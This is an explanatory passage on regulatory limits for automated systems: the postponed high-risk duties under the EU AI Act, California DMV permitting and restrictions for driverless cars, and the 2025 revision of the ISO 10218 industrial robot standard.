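The EU AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but lawmakers have postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Machinery makers should check the amended text before planning around August 2028, because the negotiations also dealt with leaving AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation.

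The California DMV must approve a permit before a manufacturer deploys driverless cars on public roads, and the manufacturer must prepare a structured safety case for the hardware, software and operations. The DMV can later restrict fleet size, location, speed and the weather in which the cars operate when public safety requires it. These restrictions limit the cars' authority as a speed limit in the conveyor's drive would, except that a regulator sets them. Local emergency officials can also close an area electronically, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

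The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. An arm that meets part 1 can still be part of an unsafe cell, for example if the gripper holds a knife. The new edition states functional safety requirements more explicitly and includes guidance on contact between people and robots that ISO previously published separately. It also covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety. Following the standard is voluntary in itself, and it gives a legal presumption of conformity with an EU law only if the Official Journal lists the standard for that law.
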